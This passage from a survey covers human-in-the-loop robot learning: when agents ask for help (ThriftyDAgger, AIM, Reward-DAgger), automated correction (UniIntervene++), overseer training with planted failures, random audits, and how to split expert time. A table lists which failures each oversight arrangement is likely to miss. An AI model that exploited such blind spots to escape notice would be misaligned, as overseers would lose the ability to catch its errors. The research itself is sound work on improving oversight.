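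Asking takes up the overseer's time, and many of the answers would only confirm that a mismatch was harmless. Removing those false alarms can also do harm, as it did in the blind-spot games, where the false alarms had kept the agent away from danger. For each state, a designer could record both whether the agent's action was acceptable and whether it differed from the overseer's. The agent could learn what counts as a failure from the first record and use the second as a reason to ask for help when it is about to leave the overseer's route.

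### Letting the agent ask for help

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates three choices: who controls feedback collection, when to request feedback and how to weight it. A designer can therefore change the timing of feedback without changing the training rule.

An overseer who decides when to step in has to watch all the time. In ThriftyDAgger, the agent decides when to ask for help, using estimates of novelty and risk. Novelty is how much several policies trained on different samples of the same data disagree. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. The designer chooses a target rate of requests, such as 1% of steps, and the agent asks for help when either estimate would be among the highest 1% in the states it has visited.

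Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to thread a ring onto a cylinder. The trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a robot trained with a person deciding when to intervene. Removing either of the two estimates reduced the 73 successes to 49.

Better timing may not explain the whole gain, because ThriftyDAgger also kept the person in control for longer. A successful training run included an average of 44 human actions, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger, so the policy probably had more examples to learn from. ThriftyDAgger had fewer takeovers, averaging 0.88 per run compared with 1.49. On these averages, it saves effort only if each switch of control takes the person as much effort as about 38 steps of steering, not counting the time HG-DAgger's overseer spends watching.

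Several robots are harder to watch than one. In a study with 10 people, each supervising three simulated robots, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when people had to monitor all three themselves. With ThriftyDAgger, people also played a memory game between requests for help.

An agent's uncertainty can be a poor guide to danger. In a driving example from Cai and colleagues, the uncertainty estimate did not trigger a request for help when the car in front suddenly turned right, but it did on a later curve where the agent was driving well. Their alternative, AIM, predicts when the agent will disagree with the expert. On a simple test road, the AIM agent asked for help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while the ThriftyDAgger agent also asked often in places where it had little need for help. AIM assumes that the expert always acts correctly.

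Reward-DAgger monitors task progress, and the robot asks for help only after progress has fallen or stalled. Li and colleagues used the same settings for four real-robot tasks and raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points over two rounds of training. The final policies beat ThriftyDAgger's on three of the four tasks, although with only 20 attempts per test, some of these differences could be chance. The robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before asking for help, so the method is less suitable where a failure is dangerous or hard to undo.

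### Handing corrections to software

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the corrections as well as their timing. A learned scheduler chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, and a program written for the task. The scheduler's reward is reduced whenever it uses the controller or the program, and people can still override the system in an emergency. On five real tasks, the robot's average success rate was 89.67% and people controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 83.67% and 54.03% for HIL-SERL.

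Much of the human work shifted to writing the task program and standing by, and the figure for human control does not include the standby time. Automated or human help still controlled 56.04% of training steps, and nearly all of that help was automated. Without the task program, the robot failed completely on both tasks tested.

Good automated help can hide how weak the robot's own policy is. Lin and colleagues' system therefore regularly withholds help for a short period and checks whether the robot advances far enough along a demonstrated path without straying from it. After the robot passes several checks, the unassisted periods get longer. These periods resemble audits, but the scoring is automatic, and Lin and colleagues did not test how much they contribute. In their review of self-improving robots, Luo and colleagues warn that automatic checks can miss what they do not sense, and that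 training can then reinforce the error.

### Failures that look safe to the agent

The table lists the failures that each arrangement is likely to miss. These follow from how the methods work, and no experiment has compared all six.

| Who or what decides | What prompts feedback | Failures likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer | Trouble that the overseer notices | Those during lapses of attention, or that the overseer does not recognise |
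| The agent, with ThriftyDAgger | Disagreement between policies, or a low estimated chance of success | Those in familiar-looking states where all the policies make the same mistake |
| The agent, with AIM | Predicted disagreement with the expert | Those unlike anything in the expert's data, or that depend on something the agent cannot see |
| A progress model, with Reward-DAgger | Progress that falls or stalls | Sudden accidents, and harm that does not slow the task |
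| A scheduler, with UniIntervene++ | A higher estimated value for assisted control | Harm that the task reward does not measure |
| A random draw | Chance | Those the draw happens to miss, or that the auditor does not recognise |

Neither of ThriftyDAgger's estimates would flag the ambulance, because the agent sees it as a familiar white car. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that an agent with a flawed representation of the situation cannot learn well-calibrated uncertainty.

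If the agent ranks the ambulance among the safest 20% of its states, lowering the threshold for asking would make it ask for help in more than 80% of states before it asked about the ambulance. A random audit of 5% of steps has a 5% chance of picking the ambulance step, regardless of how the agent ranks it. The audit comes too late to prevent that failure, but the designer can learn from it that the agent needs help near large white vehicles.

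### Teaching the overseer

None of these changes helps much with an overseer who oversteers at every takeover. MIND MELD corrected such habits afterwards by adjusting the labels. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) instead told people what was wrong with their teaching so that they could improve it. The system predicts a person's errors while they teach, without needing the best actions for that task.

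In driving-simulator experiments, this feedback reduced two kinds of error in people's demonstrations (p < 0.001). The agents also learned new tasks better (p = 0.045), though this only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold. Because the feedback depends on a standard of good driving, it could train people out of a genuine preference.

Designers can plant known failures to estimate how many real ones overseers miss and to give overseers practice in noticing them. Anthropic similarly inserted dangerous commands into coding sessions. Suppose an overseer catches 30 of 40 planted failures, or 75%, and 120 real ones. If real failures are as easy to notice as planted ones, there were probably about 160 real failures, and the overseer missed about 40 of them. Showing the overseer the ten planted failures they missed might teach them what to look for.

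### Dividing a fixed amount of human time

Whether feedback on the agent's own states is worth collecting depends partly on how the expert's effort is measured. Foster and colleagues counted whole runs and found no general advantage over demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual states. A state-action pair from a demonstration counts as 1 unit of effort, and a label on a state that the agent reached counts as C units, where C is at least 1. In their method, STAGGER, the agent performs a run, the expert labels one randomly chosen state from it, and the agent updates its policy before the next run.

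Suppose a designer can afford N labels on the agent's own states. Let T be the number of steps in a run, R the most that a run can earn, and u the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With B candidate policies, and leaving out minor terms, the upper limits on the loss are proportional to

u · T · log B / N for labels on the agent's own states,

R · T · log B / (C · N) for demonstrations with the same total cost.

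The labels have the better guarantee if C, the cost of one label relative to one demonstrated pair, is well below R/u, where R is the most a run can earn and u is the most a mistake can lose. If a run can earn 100 points and a mistake loses at most 5, the labels are better value until one costs about 20 times as much as a demonstrated pair. These are worst-case limits, so the ratio is only a rough guide to a real task.

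Combining demonstrations and corrections can work better than using either alone. Li and Zhang describe a car driving along the edge of a cliff. A wrong move at the edge sends it over, and the run is lost. Sometimes the car slips onto a safe slope, where a wrong move takes it to a rest area that it has to learn to leave.

The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations do not show how to leave it. An agent that starts without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff and is slow to collect useful labels. Demonstrations can teach it to stay on the edge, and a few labels can then teach it to leave the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, starting with 800 demonstrated pairs and then collecting labels worked much better than either source alone for the same total effort. With only 200 pairs, the agent still had to learn much of the edge by falling.

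Li and Zhang also tested mixtures on four simulated robots, with demonstrations making up between an eighth and a half of the labels. When both kinds of label cost the same, the mixtures did about as well as STAGGER alone, and better on one robot. When labels on the agent's own states cost twice as much, mixtures with a suitable share of demonstrations did better than either demonstrations or STAGGER alone.

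This work assumes an expert who never makes mistakes, and it ignores the resources needed to run and watch the agent. Counting the time spent watching can change a comparison considerably. Cai and colleagues counted every step that an expert monitored as a full step of involvement. By this measure, 2,000 steps of involvement yielded about 1,900 expert actions with AIM but only about 900 with HG-DAgger, whose expert spent the rest of the time watching.

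Neither study estimates how much overseer time audits take. Suppose a team has ten hours of an overseer's time. Auditing 500 steps at 20 seconds each would take nearly three hours. The team could start with two hours of demonstrations, to help the agent get far enough for corrections to be useful, and spend the remaining five or so hours on corrections. This split is only a starting point, and the team can use the audit results to decide how to spend the next ten hours.

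| What the audit mostly finds | Likely cause | Where to spend more time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in situations that a competent overseer often meets | Too few examples | Demonstrations of those situations |
| Small drifts that grow | Missing recoveries | Demonstrations with disturbed controls |
| Failures long after the agent has gone off course | Few labels on the agent's own states | Corrections and answers to its requests |
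| Failures that happened while someone was watching | Missed takeovers | Planted failures and shorter sessions |
| Failures in states that look safe to the agent | Something the agent cannot see | More random audits, and better sensors |

The agent can also train on the labels from an audit, but the next estimate needs a newly drawn sample because retraining changes both the states the agent reaches and what it does in them.
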